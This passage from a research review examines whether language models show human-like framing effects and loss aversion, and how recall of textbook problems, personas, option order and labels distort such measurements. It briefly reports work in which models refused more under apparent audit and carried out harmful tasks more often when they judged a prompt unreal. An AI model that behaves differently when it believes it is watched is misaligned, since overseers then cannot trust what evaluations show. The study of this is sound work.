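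| Chance of saving everyone | Gambles when the text is about lives saved | Gambles when the text is about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Below one half | 11.3% | 60.0% |
| One half | 21.9% | 46.9% |
| Above one half | 84.4% | 93.8% |
| All prompts | 45.4% | 74.1% |
| Students in 1981 (one third) | 28% | 78% |

Averaged over all prompts, GPT-3 gambled more when the text was about deaths than when it was about lives saved, as people do, and Jones and Steinhardt call the results qualitatively similar to the human ones. But GPT-3 seems to have responded more to the stated probability of success than to the wording. When the text was about lives saved, raising that probability increased gambling by 73 points, whereas switching between the two wordings never made a difference of more than 49 points.

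The value function doesn't predict this. For α = 0.88, it favours the sure option for lives saved at every probability, although its advantage shrinks as the gamble gets safer. A script of playing safe with gains would also favour the sure option throughout. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might also gamble more at high probabilities, but they had no human answers for comparison. At probabilities below one half, GPT-3 still showed the human pattern in prompts whose numbers mostly differed from the original, which is evidence against recall of the exact figures. The story and wording were almost unchanged, though, so GPT-3 could still have been continuing a familiar text with new numbers.

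Jones and Steinhardt's prompts said "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", which removed an ambiguity in the original problem. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the sure programme is better in the first version than in the second, so switching to the risky programme in the second is reasonable. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, cites human studies by David Mandel in which the framing effect largely disappeared once the analysis allowed for how people interpret the quantities. Because the prompts gave exact numbers, this ambiguity can't easily explain GPT-3's answers.

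Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, found a similar fragility across a wider set of classic experiments. GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on many tasks presented as short written scenarios, yet small changes to the scenarios could lead it "vastly astray". If a model succeeds on the published wording but fails on a slight variation, its success probably came partly from recalling that wording. These results are mainly of historical interest, since a more capable model may handle the variations easily. Its success would remove the evidence of recall without showing how it reached its answers.

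### Naming the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) designed a set of tests called PsyAgentBench to separate these explanations. The tests rerun classic psychology experiments on language models and vary two features independently. The first is whether the prompt names the experiment (the named condition) or presents the same task as routine work, without psychological vocabulary (the blind condition). The second is whether the scenario is the textbook one or an invented one with the same structure. In the invented version of the framing experiment, fictional logistics failures replace the disease.

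Bose ran the framing test on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at a temperature of 0.7 and with 154 to 160 usable answers in each condition. The score is the share of sure choices when the outcomes are gains minus the share when they are losses. For the students in 1981 it was 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50. Without a persona in the prompt, the model's scores were:

| Scenario | Blind | Named |
|---|---|---|
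| Textbook disease problem | 0.020 | 0.619 |
| Invented logistics failure | 0.019 | 0.787 |

The model showed a large framing effect when the prompt named the experiment and almost none when it didn't. In the named textbook condition, it took the sure option 99.4% of the time when outcomes were framed as gains and 37.5% of the time when they were framed as losses. The difference between the two frames is close to the human one, but the model almost never chose the gamble in the gain frame, while more than a quarter of the students did.

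The framing effect grew by 17 points when the disease was removed from the text, but it should have shrunk if the model had been recalling its answer to the disease problem. Another of Bose's experiments did find a drop that recall could explain. It adapts Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which several people secretly working with the experimenter give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. In the blind condition, gpt-oss-120B never went along with them. When the prompt named the study, it did so in 83.3% of trials with the textbook lines but in only 39.2% with invented symbols.

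Bose accepts that the increase does not rule out imitation. A model that has learned that framing experiments produce an asymmetry between gains and losses can reproduce that asymmetry in any story. It might do so more readily in a new story, for which it has no memorised answer. Naming the experiment may also act as an instruction, because telling a model that it is in a framing study comes close to telling it that the framing should matter.

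The script explanation doesn't fit all of Bose's results. The sunk-cost experiment, which tests whether people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, is also a textbook classic, but naming it had no effect on gpt-oss-120B, which scored 0.000 in every condition without a persona. Bose's scenarios stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, and this may have overridden the script. However, the right answer was just as plain in the conformity experiment, where the model sometimes stated the correct length of the line and then deliberately gave the group's answer. Naming an experiment therefore doesn't reliably produce the textbook result, and these data don't explain when it does.

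Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Bose describes earlier work in which reasoning models refused more often when they seemed to be under audit, and carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised a prompt as unreal. The named condition makes the test as obvious as possible. Bose points out that a learned script and a general response to being tested would both produce the results in the table, and proposes giving the model a wrong label to distinguish them. If a prompt introduced the disease problem as a study of anchoring (the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate) and the framing effect vanished, the model would have been following the label rather than identifying the experiment from its structure.

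### What the blind zeros can show

In both blind conditions, gpt-oss-120B took the sure option nearly every time, for gains and for losses, which left almost no room for a framing effect to appear. The blind results are therefore weak evidence that the model has no general disposition to respond to framing.

Suppose the model took the sure option in 159 of 160 answers about gains and in 156 of 160 about losses. (Bose doesn't report the separate blind rates, so these are illustrative.) The score would be only 0.019, but both rates are near the ceiling. Under the logistic model, the same sensitivity to wording would lower a rate of 67% to 33%, giving a score of about 0.34. A difference of three answers out of 160 could also be chance, so the test can't distinguish substantial sensitivity from none.

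To test whether the wording affects a model's choice, a researcher would have to make the sure option less attractive until the model took it about half the time, for instance by having it save 150 people instead of 200, and then compare the two wordings. Bose's data include an unplanned case similar to this. One persona brought both blind rates down to near 50% and still produced no human-like framing effect, but a persona may change more than the model's general caution.

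The blind zeros also don't rule out loss aversion. A respondent with a λ of 2.25 that takes the sure option as its reference point would refuse the gamble in both versions, as gpt-oss-120B did, and so would one that simply prefers certainty.

Another limitation is that the larger effect on invented content comes from comparing only two stories, since each domain had a single fixed scenario. The 17-point increase is probably too large to be sampling error, but it could come from something specific to the logistics failure. For example, a model might gamble more readily with a supply network than with patients' lives, which alone would lower its share of sure choices for losses. Bose therefore calls the result suggestive. The framing test also covered only one model. In the conformity experiment, naming the study had almost no effect on two Llama models without a persona, so there is no reason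 to assume that naming a framing study would affect them.

### What a check for memorisation can rule out

The most direct check for memorisation is to give the model the beginning of the disease problem and ask it to continue. If it reproduces the original descriptions of the programmes word for word, the text was in its training data. A failure to reproduce them is only weak evidence that the problem is new to the model, because an assistant may paraphrase instead of reciting, and a model can learn the point of a problem without its exact wording. Even a successful continuation doesn't show that the model used the memorised text when it chose a programme.

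Different checks for memorisation can give conflicting results for the same model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied several to six models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Most of the models lost accuracy when the questions were paraphrased or referred to their subject indirectly, with an average drop of 0.20 in both law and ethics between the original and the indirect wording. DeepSeek-R1 lost very little, which on its own would suggest that it had memorised little. But when the models had to guess hidden parts of the questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored the highest of the six (76.6%) on a measure that counted partial matches, and zero on exact recall. The paper interprets this as memory spread across many fragments instead of stored as whole sentences. A model with that kind of memory could show no sign of memorisation when asked to complete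 the text of the disease problem, and still be influenced by what it had read about it.

The remaining checks change the problem and observe whether the human pattern survives. The three routes predict different results:

| Change to the problem | Recall of this problem | Script for framing studies | General disposition (α below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers, same story | pattern weakens, unless the story alone triggers it | pattern stays | pattern stays |
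| New story, experiment named | pattern disappears | pattern stays | pattern stays |
| New story, blind | pattern disappears | pattern stays only if the model recognises the structure | pattern stays |
| Sure option clearly better | may still gamble with deaths | may still gamble with deaths | takes the sure option both times |

The last row needs numbers that make the familiar answer differ from the sensible one. If programme A saves 500 of the 600 people for certain and B is unchanged, the choice is between 100 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. The value function gives −58λ for A and −186λ for B, so a respondent with the human α clearly prefers A, whatever its λ. A model that still chose B would be repeating the usual answer to problems about deaths and ignoring the numbers. Choosing A would be less informative, since a model could recall the usual answer and correct it after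 doing the arithmetic.

New stories are the strongest check against recall, provided there are enough of them that no single story determines the result. They are a weak check against a script, because a model can recognise the structure without a label. A framing experiment is easy to identify from its combination of a contrast between saving and dying, a certain option beside a gamble, and equal expected values. Asking the model afterwards whether it recognised the experiment helps only partly, because the question is leading.

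### New scenarios and classic items

Payne, of King's College London, tried to avoid recall by writing all his scenarios himself. They included a business merger, a career change, the last minutes of a championship game and several international crises. Each offered three options instead of the usual two: a guaranteed 0.5 points of whatever was at stake, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points. The expected value was always 0.5. Five models (GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking) answered every scenario 25 times in a version about gains and 25 times in one about losses.

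The results varied widely across scenarios. In the championship game, the models took the safest option 88.8% of the time when the teams were level, and the riskiest 85.6% of the time when their team was behind. In the career scenario the pattern reversed, and the models chose the safe option 87.2% of the time for losses and 41.6% for gains. In the merger the wording made almost no difference. In a border dispute, the models chose the middle option of matching the opponent's forces 74.8% of the time for losses and 32.5% for gains.

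Payne takes this variation as proof that the models weren't merely applying a memorised rule to gamble more when facing losses, since such a rule should have produced the same result in every scenario. He concludes that they acquired human habits of judgment along with human language. His argument does count against a rule that a model applies everywhere, but a model could still apply the rule to stories that resemble the textbook case and respond to the details of other stories.

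The gain and loss versions of Payne's scenarios also differ in more than their description. In the championship game, the scores are level with two minutes left in the gain version, but the team is 15 points behind in the loss version. A coach who is 15 points behind should take risks, whatever their attitude to losses, because playing safe makes defeat certain. GPT-4o gave this reason when it chose the riskiest option. In the career scenario, the gain version describes growing fields, while the loss version describes an industry with widespread layoffs, which is a good reason to accept a guaranteed job. The models may have responded sensibly to different circumstances. A framing effect in the disease problem is informative because both versions have the same consequences. Payne gave up this feature to get unfamiliar material. His items don't isolate loss aversion either. If up to 2 points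 will be lost without action, every option in the loss version leads to a loss of between 0 and 2 points, and λ cancels as before.

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 a version in mathematical notation, with no story. GPT-4o called the options equivalent in 196 of 200 answers and o3 in all 200. He takes this as evidence that the effect lies in the language of the scenarios. But the prompt defined the value function as V(Δ) = Δ, where Δ is the change from the reference point, and asked for the option with the highest expected value. This sets α and λ to 1, so the only correct answer is that the options are equal. When he required the models to choose one, they took the certain option in all 399 valid answers, for both gains and losses. These answers are at ceiling, as in Bose's blind conditions, so no effect of wording could appear.

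In one of these answers, o3 called the function in the prompt the "prospect-theory" value function, although the prompt called it only a reference point problem. One remark among hundreds of answers is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a model can identify the theory behind a test when the prompt doesn't name it. Payne's scenarios will not stay unfamiliar to models, because he has published them with the models' answers. Bose has also released the PsyAgentBench materials, so anyone who uses either set on a newer model needs to check again whether the model has seen them.

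In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) mostly made the opposite choice, keeping sixteen questions from the classic literature on human bias close to their original wording. They gave each question to twelve models 100 times. The main text reports no check for memorisation. In one item, the respondent has already received $1,000 and chooses between winning $500 for certain and an even chance of winning $1,000 or nothing. In its partner, the respondent has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The final amounts are the same, but people typically choose the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. Both versions appeared in the same prompt, which probably made the experiment easier to recognise, even though the models were told to treat them separately.

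The larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences and more correct answers to questions about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may explain the trend in preferences. Memorisation could explain both trends. Textbooks usually give the correct solution to a probability puzzle along with the typical mistake, so a model that had memorised more of this material would get more puzzles right. For questions about preferences, textbooks report the answer most people gave, so the same model would also give more human-like answers.

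Bini and colleagues also used two recent experiments with newly generated material, in which models forecast a random series or decided how much to invest after seeing a stock chart. The models could not have memorised answers about this new material, and the results broadly agreed with those from the classic questions. However, the investment task measured how much visually striking price movements influence the amount invested, so it does not show whether the models had memorised their answers to the loss-aversion question.

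That question, which comes from a 2003 survey of behavioural finance, gave very different results from the pair about the $500:

| Model | Human-like on the $500 pair (λ cancels) | Human-like on the loss-aversion question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 reversed its choice between gains and losses every time and never gave the loss-averse answer. A researcher who used the $500 pair or the disease problem to test for loss aversion would have been wrong about GPT-4's answers to the question designed to detect it.

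## Personas and reports of how people behave

When a prompt only names an experiment, the model has to recall the human result. A prompt can also state that result, or describe the person whose answer the model should give. If λ then changes to match the prompt, it is unclear whose attitude the gambles measure.

### Reports of other people's choices

In the third of their four studies, Yechiam and Tarabeih described a fictitious experiment to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. The experiment used their list of six coin tosses, each with a gain of $6 and a loss of between $2 and $7. In one version the participants were loss averse. Half accepted the toss with a $3 loss, 55% rejected the $4 loss, and 60% rejected the $5 loss. In the other version they were gain seeking, and 65% accepted even the toss with a $6 loss. Yechiam and Tarabeih then asked the models whether they would accept each of the same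 six tosses.

Mean λ was higher after the loss-averse version of the description than after the gain-seeking one. Qwen scored 1.74 and about 0.94 respectively, while GPT-4o scored about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the number of participants in the experiment from 10,583 to 43 made no significant difference. With 43 people, a 60% majority has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the population may have no such majority. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy behaviour without statistical reasoning.

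Qwen's scores suggest a simple form of copying. In the loss-averse version, a respondent who sided with the majority on every toss, and accepted the tied one, would accept the $3 loss and reject the $4 loss. The midpoint estimator then gives (6/4 + 6/3) / 2 = 1.75. In the gain-seeking version, the same rule means accepting the $6 loss and rejecting the $7 loss, which gives 0.93. Qwen's means almost exactly match these values. Its answers in the two versions also differed most for losses of $4 to $6, the three tosses on which the two majorities disagreed. Qwen probably looked up each toss in the description and gave the majority's answer. Copying in this way doesn't require any attitude to losses, and it works equally well whether the description covers 43 people or 10,583.

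A better test would describe people's choices on some gambles and ask about others. Wang and colleagues did something similar with much smaller models. They put up to 40 sample choices in the prompt, all generated by one utility function, and asked the models to choose in the same way between new lotteries. Adding more examples did not improve accuracy. Larger models may do better, but copying a listed answer is easier than inferring an attitude from some choices and applying it to new ones.

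GPT-4o followed the description less than Qwen did. When it answered all the tosses together instead of one at a time, the description affected only its answer to the even bet.

### Imitation or obedience

In their fourth study, Yechiam and Tarabeih replaced the fictitious experiment with the abstracts of the three human meta-analyses, whose estimates of λ range from 1.07 to 1.96. GPT-4o showed the most loss aversion after the abstract with the highest estimate, with a mean λ of 1.79. Its mean was 1.04 after the abstract with the lowest estimate and 1.09 with no text. With the full papers in the prompt, the means for the same two papers were 1.52 and 1.08. Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore warn that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies.

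One objection is that the prompt told the models to answer using "only" the information provided. A model that followed this instruction would base its decisions on the coefficient in the abstract. With λ = 1.96, it would risk up to 6/1.96 = $3.06 to win $6, so it would accept the $3 loss, reject the $4 loss and score 1.75. With λ = 1.07, it would risk up to $5.61 and score 1.10. GPT-4o's results are close to both scores.

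| Text in the prompt | λ if the model follows the text exactly | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse participants (Study 3) | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking participants (Study 3) | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Abstract reporting λ = 1.96 (Study 4) | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting λ = 1.07 (Study 4) | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Obedience to the instruction can't explain all the results in the table. Qwen received the same instruction in Study 4 and its λ reached only 1.17, yet it copied almost perfectly in Study 3, for which the paper describes no such instruction. The objection therefore doesn't apply literally to Study 3, but a milder version does, because a prompt that lists people's answers to six tosses and then presents the same six tosses implies that the model should use the list. For GPT-4o, the gap between the most and least loss-averse text was 0.17 in Study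 3 and 0.74 in Study 4. The instruction may account for much of the larger shift, although the texts also differed in other ways. Testing this would require a condition that includes the abstract but asks the model to decide for itself.

The first two studies asked for the model's "own preferences". Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. When the sure amount was 10, people's reported preference swayed the choice in 37.5% of sessions. When it was 5, following that preference meant giving up half the expected value, and the figure fell to 17.0%. The models' choices evidently depended on both the reported preference and the payoff, so the models were not simply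 copying people.

In the Study 2 prompt, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger amount, so this choice doesn't show which currency they like, yet the models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical. But the models were also told that people "tend to treat them differently" and were given the choices as examples, so a cooperative reader might well conclude that people like Tenits.

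The experiments also don't fully support the warning about self-fulfilling prophecies, because they tested papers placed directly before the question, not papers in the training text. GPT-4o has almost certainly been trained on many accounts of loss aversion that put λ near 2, yet it scored far below that when no text was added to the prompt.

### Characters in the prompt

A persona is a character or trait that the prompt tells the model to adopt. It can shift answers even when the prompt doesn't report what anyone chose. Wang and colleagues gave six models a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use to assess risk tolerance. One item offers a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. A total score of 18 or less counts as low risk tolerance, 23 to 28 as average, and 33 or more as high.

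| Model | Cautious persona | No persona | Aggressive persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |

The instruction-tuned models' scores ranged from low to high risk tolerance across the personas. The base models' scores varied less, although those of Qwen's base model still ranged over 20 points. The questionnaire measures risk tolerance and doesn't estimate λ. The personas also nearly specified the answers. One described a "cautious, risk-averse investor" and another a retiree who could not afford any losses, so a model that takes the $1,000 after reading either is following an instruction.

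*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a rich persona with $10,000 and the goal of avoiding unnecessary risk, and a poor persona with $50 and the goal of taking calculated risks. The poor persona gambled for 34 times as long and labelled its strategy risk seeking in 85% of rounds. The paper argues that this behavior goes beyond what the prompt prescribed. The size of the difference does, but the prompt had already told the poor persona to take more risk than the rich one, and the two personas also started with very different amounts of money.

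A persona can change answers about risk without mentioning risk. In the framing test, Bose used one sentence to describe gpt-oss-120B as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". When the prompt named the experiment, this persona changed the effect from 0.619 to −0.319, so the model gambled more when the text was about gains. With the invented logistics story, the effect went from 0.787 to −0.456. When the prompt did not name the experiment, the same persona produced effects of only 0.037 and −0.144.

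The reversal was much larger when the model could identify the experiment, so a plausible explanation is that it followed the word "disagreeing" by contradicting the textbook result. Bose also treats the reversal as the effect of a particular sentence, not as evidence that the model had adopted a low-agreeableness trait. The result concerns only framing, because λ cancels in this task.

However, giving a model a persona does not always change its fitted loss-aversion coefficient, λ. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) used 400 short biographies, half of men and half of women. Asked to classify each person's attitude to risk, Llama 3 8B Instruct called 94.5% of the women risk averse but only 24.5% of the men. When investing on their behalf, it put $6.33 of every $10 into shares for the men and $5.11 for the women. But when it chose between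 gambles and sure amounts in character, its fitted λ was 0.52 for men and 0.49 for women. For OLMo 2 7B Instruct, the values were 1.03 and 1.04.

Even personas written to differ in risk attitude had little effect. Llama's λ was 0.42 for characters who sought risk with both gains and losses and 0.32 for characters who avoided it with both, although the risk-avoiding characters should have had the higher value. Liu and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of statements, one that suited a persona's risk attitude and one that did not. Afterwards, Llama's values were 0.16 and 0.55, which is the right order, but both were still below 1.

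Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can classify a character's attitude but can't apply it in a complex decision. The prompt told the models to base their choices on the risk preference they inferred from the persona, so a missing instruction doesn't explain the failure. The prompt also stated each gamble's expected value, which may have pushed the models towards the same answers for every character.

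Another problem with the estimate is that the fitting formula, as printed, compares a gamble's value directly with a sum of money, without first converting that value back into dollars. If a respondent treats a gamble with only losses as equal to its expected loss, the formula gives λ = 1, however the respondent weighs losses against gains. OLMo's values near 1 may therefore mean only that its answers stayed close to the gambles' expected values.

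### Whose attitude the answers express

One interpretation of the persona results is that a language model has no attitude to losses apart from the character in the prompt. It has learned to continue texts by both cautious retirees and reckless traders, so it can produce either one's answers. Llama's scores of 14.7 and 42.2 came from the same parameters, and nothing shows that one is more truly its own than the other. Even without an assigned persona, the model still has to answer as some character. For example, one of the neutral prompts that Wang and colleagues used begins "You are an AI assistant". If this interpretation is right, λ describes a model together with a prompt, and a claim that GPT-4o is loss averse is incomplete without the prompt.

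If this account is right, we might expect base models to change character most easily, since nobody has trained them to be assistants. In the questionnaire, however, their answers changed less with the persona. This is weak evidence against the account, because base models also follow instructions less reliably, and a model that picked answer letters at random would score near the middle of the scale whatever the persona.

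One can accept that the default assistant is a character and still argue that it is the one that matters, because developers use post-training to give it a consistent manner and people meet it when they ask a question without assigning a persona. On this view, a test without a persona measures something real, provided the assistant's answers are stable.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for such stability. Models played companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company could develop safely or move faster and risk losing everything if it won. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano chose the risky option 17% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, while people averaged 56%. People's individual rates covered almost the whole range, but each model stayed within a fairly narrow band. From five rounds of play, a small decision tree correctly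 identified 96.7% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's players and only 33.2% of the humans.

So models can have recognisable habits without an assigned persona, at least in this game, which does not measure λ. Those habits may depend on the wording. Pham and colleagues found that a Qwen model never chose the risky option when the story was about technology, but chose it up to a third of the time in other stories with identical rules. The same model often lost track of the state of the game, so its choices may be poor evidence of how it treats risk in any of the stories.

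A model could also have a default attitude to losses and be easy to steer away from it, so the large persona effects don't rule out a default. An actor can give a gambler's answers on request and still be cautious afterwards. People's measured λ also changes with the test, even with the order of the losses, but few would conclude that people have no attitude to losses.

If a default exists, it should still affect a model's answers under a persona, so two models playing the same character should answer differently. The results of Liu and colleagues fit this, since λ differed far more between Llama and OLMo than between any two groups of biographies, but the problems with that estimate limit how much can be concluded from it.

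The comparison with actors is imperfect because we can learn what an actor is like offstage, for example from how they spend their own money, whereas a model's default answers are also responses to a prompt. A model's default can therefore only mean the answers that stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter. This makes the dispute partly empirical. If an irrelevant detail changes λ as much as a description of a cautious person does, the model has no default worth reporting. If λ changes only when the prompt gives a reason for it to change, we can speak of the assistant's own λ, and the persona results show how far a user can shift it.

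### What an informative persona test needs

That comparison first requires personas that do not name the outcome. Instead of "risk averse", the prompt could describe someone who keeps every receipt and has never let an insurance policy lapse. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) partly does this. Its personas state what the agent intends to do when a choice carries risk, but they do not mention the foraging game the agent then plays, and the agent has to discover the dangers itself. The personas therefore cannot simply tell the agent how to play, though the word "risk" still hints at the outcome. A persona for loss aversion would also have to change choices between mixed gambles without changing choices between gambles that cannot lose, whereas a generally cautious character would refuse both kinds.

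A persona that doesn't mention risk can change more than a model's attitude to risk. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), three of four models chose the gamble with less variable payoffs at different rates under two contrasting personality settings, labelled T and F. The researchers then added the expected payoffs to the prompt without changing the gambles. In Llama 3.1 8B, this altered 82.5% of the choices under T and 50.0% of those under F. The two settings may therefore have differed partly in how the model used the expected payoffs.

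The test also needs an identity with no traits, to separate the effect of a particular character from the effect of having any character. Bose proposes using only a name but has not yet run this condition. Pham and colleagues included a neutral sentence as long as their personas. A name is not entirely neutral, given how differently Llama classified men and women, so averaging over many names would be safer.

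Researchers should also check whether a persona changes choices that it should not affect. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to choose between a volatile fund and a stable one for a user with high or low risk tolerance. They told the models that the user had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, switching from the low-risk to the high-risk persona increased how often the models chose that fund by 95 percentage points on average. When the colours were swapped, the increase was 69.5 points. Three of the models accounted for nearly all of this difference.

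Asking the model whether it had understood the persona would not have revealed the problem. Two of the affected models correctly reported the user's indifference to colour at least 97% of the time, but colour still influenced their choices. In a test of loss aversion, a persona's apparent effect on λ could depend on an incidental word in the description of the gamble.

Finally, the persona must not be so strong that every answer is the same. In another of Bose's experiments, a scripted character asked the model for a costly favour, in some cases after doing the model a favour first. The model always complied with the agreeable persona and almost never with the disagreeable one, whether or not it had received a favour, so the experiment could measure only the persona's effect. The questionnaire scores are also near a limit, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 14.7 with the cautious persona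 and the lowest possible total is 13.

If a persona makes the model reject every gamble, its answers set no upper bound on λ. When a cautious character rejects all six tosses from Study 3, the smallest loss it rejects is $2, so we know only that λ is above 6/2 = 3. Characters with a λ of 4 and a λ of 40 would give identical answers. One remedy is to test a graded series of personas beforehand, as *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* did with eight descriptions and 50 agents for each, and to keep those under which the model accepts some gambles and rejects others.

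## Prompt wording, answer order and option labels

The brochure colours that swayed the models' choice of fund are one of many prompt details with no economic meaning. A researcher who offers a model a gamble and a sure amount must decide which to put first, how to label them, whether to ask for a letter or for "yes" or "no", and whether to write the odds as "70%", "0.7" or "likely". These decisions don't change the possible gains or losses, but any of them can change the model's answer.

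### The order of the options

Suppose a model picks whichever option comes first 40% of the time, whatever it contains, and is otherwise indifferent between a gamble and a sure amount. When the sure amount comes first, the model takes it in 40% of its answers because of the position and in half of the remaining 60% by chance:

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%

A model with no preference between a sure amount and a gamble might still pick the first option 40% of the time regardless of content, and choose at random the other 60%. It would take the sure amount 70% of the time when it comes first (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) and 30% when it comes second (0.6 × 0.5). A researcher who used only the first order would report a preference for certainty, and one who used only the second would report a preference for gambling. The average over both orders is 50%, which correctly shows no preference. But a model that always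 picks the first option also averages 50%, though its answers don't depend on the options at all. The gap between orders is 40 points for the first model and 100 for the second, so a study has to report the gap as well as the mean.

Averaging the two orders also understates a real preference. If the same model takes the sure amount 90% of the time when it isn't following position, it will take it 94% of the time in one order and 54% in the other, for a mean of 74%.

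Position can directly change the estimated λ. Suppose a loss-neutral language model has β = 0.4, and position adds a constant to the logistic model that is just large enough to produce the 70% and 30% above. If "reject" always comes first, the language model needs a gain of about $14.24 to risk $10, so its λ appears to be 1.42. If "accept" always comes first, it needs only $5.76, and its λ appears to be 0.58.

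Order effects in recent models can be small on average. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models go along with users, asked its models each question 33 times, 21 times with the answers in one order and 12 in the other. Listing an answer first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points. But in 82.7% of cases the model gave the same answer all 33 times, so order had no effect there. If the average covers all cases, the whole effect comes from the other 17.3%, where it averages about 12 points. A test of loss aversion depends on cases like these, where the model's answer varies, because λ is estimated from the point where the model switches between accepting and rejecting.

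The direction of the order effect can also change with the response format. In follow-up questions, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, favored the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its view in an open reply. It favored the last-listed option by 23.3 points in a yes/no format and by 12.9 points when it had to choose between options. A correction for order based on one format may therefore increase the error in another.

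### Letters and symbols

In most prompts, the first option is also option A, so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for the letter. Brucks and Toubia (2025) separated the two in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* by varying the order of the labels independently of the order of the options. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. Each trio appeared in 32 prompts, one for each combination of label type (letters or symbols), label order, set order, question wording ("closer" or "farther"), and whether the prompt requested an explanation. Since every set appeared equally often in each position and under each label, an unbiased respondent would pick the first option, or any given label, half the time.

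GPT-4 picked the first of the two options 63.2% of the time, and when the labels were letters it picked B over C 74.3% of the time. Unfamiliar symbols nearly removed the label preference, with GPT-4 choosing % over * in only 54.2% of answers, but they strengthened the preference for the first option from 53.6% to 73.4%. Most people would probably list the sets in the order A, B, C and ask which is closer. With that prompt, GPT-4 chose B 91.7% of the time. Telling the model that order and labels were random didn't help, but averaging over the full set of prompts removed both biases.

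Brucks and Toubia used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and a task without money, so their percentages are a poor guide to how a current model treats gambles. Letters may matter less now, since *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found no effect of which letter stood for which verdict. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, researchers still dispute whether the bias comes mainly from the label or the position. Shuffling the contents while keeping A on top balances both influences on average but can't separate them. *GYROval* concludes that rearranging the options is the only workable remedy for models that return only text. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) found that worked examples in the prompt made models only marginally more robust.

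Letter preferences also affect choices involving gambles. In *Evaluating Risk Preferences in GPT Models*, a poster from Binghamton University, Chen, Domingo and Hayes gave two OpenAI models 380 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value, 50 times each. They labelled the options F and J, and randomised both the order and which option got which letter. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured J in all three versions of the prompt, while GPT-4o showed hardly any bias. Equal expected values leave little reason to prefer either option, so a slight letter bias can decide the answer. Randomising the letters kept this bias from looking like a risk preference on average, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo would have appeared risk-seeking if J had always been the gamble.

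Small changes in labels have affected measurements of preferences other than loss aversion. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices, and they concluded that earlier findings about those judgments could not be upheld.

### "Yes" and "no"

Researchers can avoid option labels by asking the model whether it accepts a gamble, but then "no" is always the cautious answer, so a bias towards answering "no" can be mistaken for loss aversion.

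In the second study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to language models and 490 people, varying the question so that "no" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. They report that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", and that people did not. If a model and people are compared on a single yes/no question, an apparent difference in risk attitude could therefore be only a difference in how they answer such questions.

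For gambles, researchers can correct for a bias toward "yes" or "no" by asking both "Would you accept this toss?" and "Would you turn this toss down?". If an otherwise indifferent model says "no" to each question 70% of the time, it accepts 30% of the tosses under the first wording and 70% under the second.

The leaning may have less to do with the word "no" than it seems. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, traces it to the order in which the prompt offers the two answers and to the phrasing of the question, and not to any shift in moral judgment. He summarises such effects in one formula:

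P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

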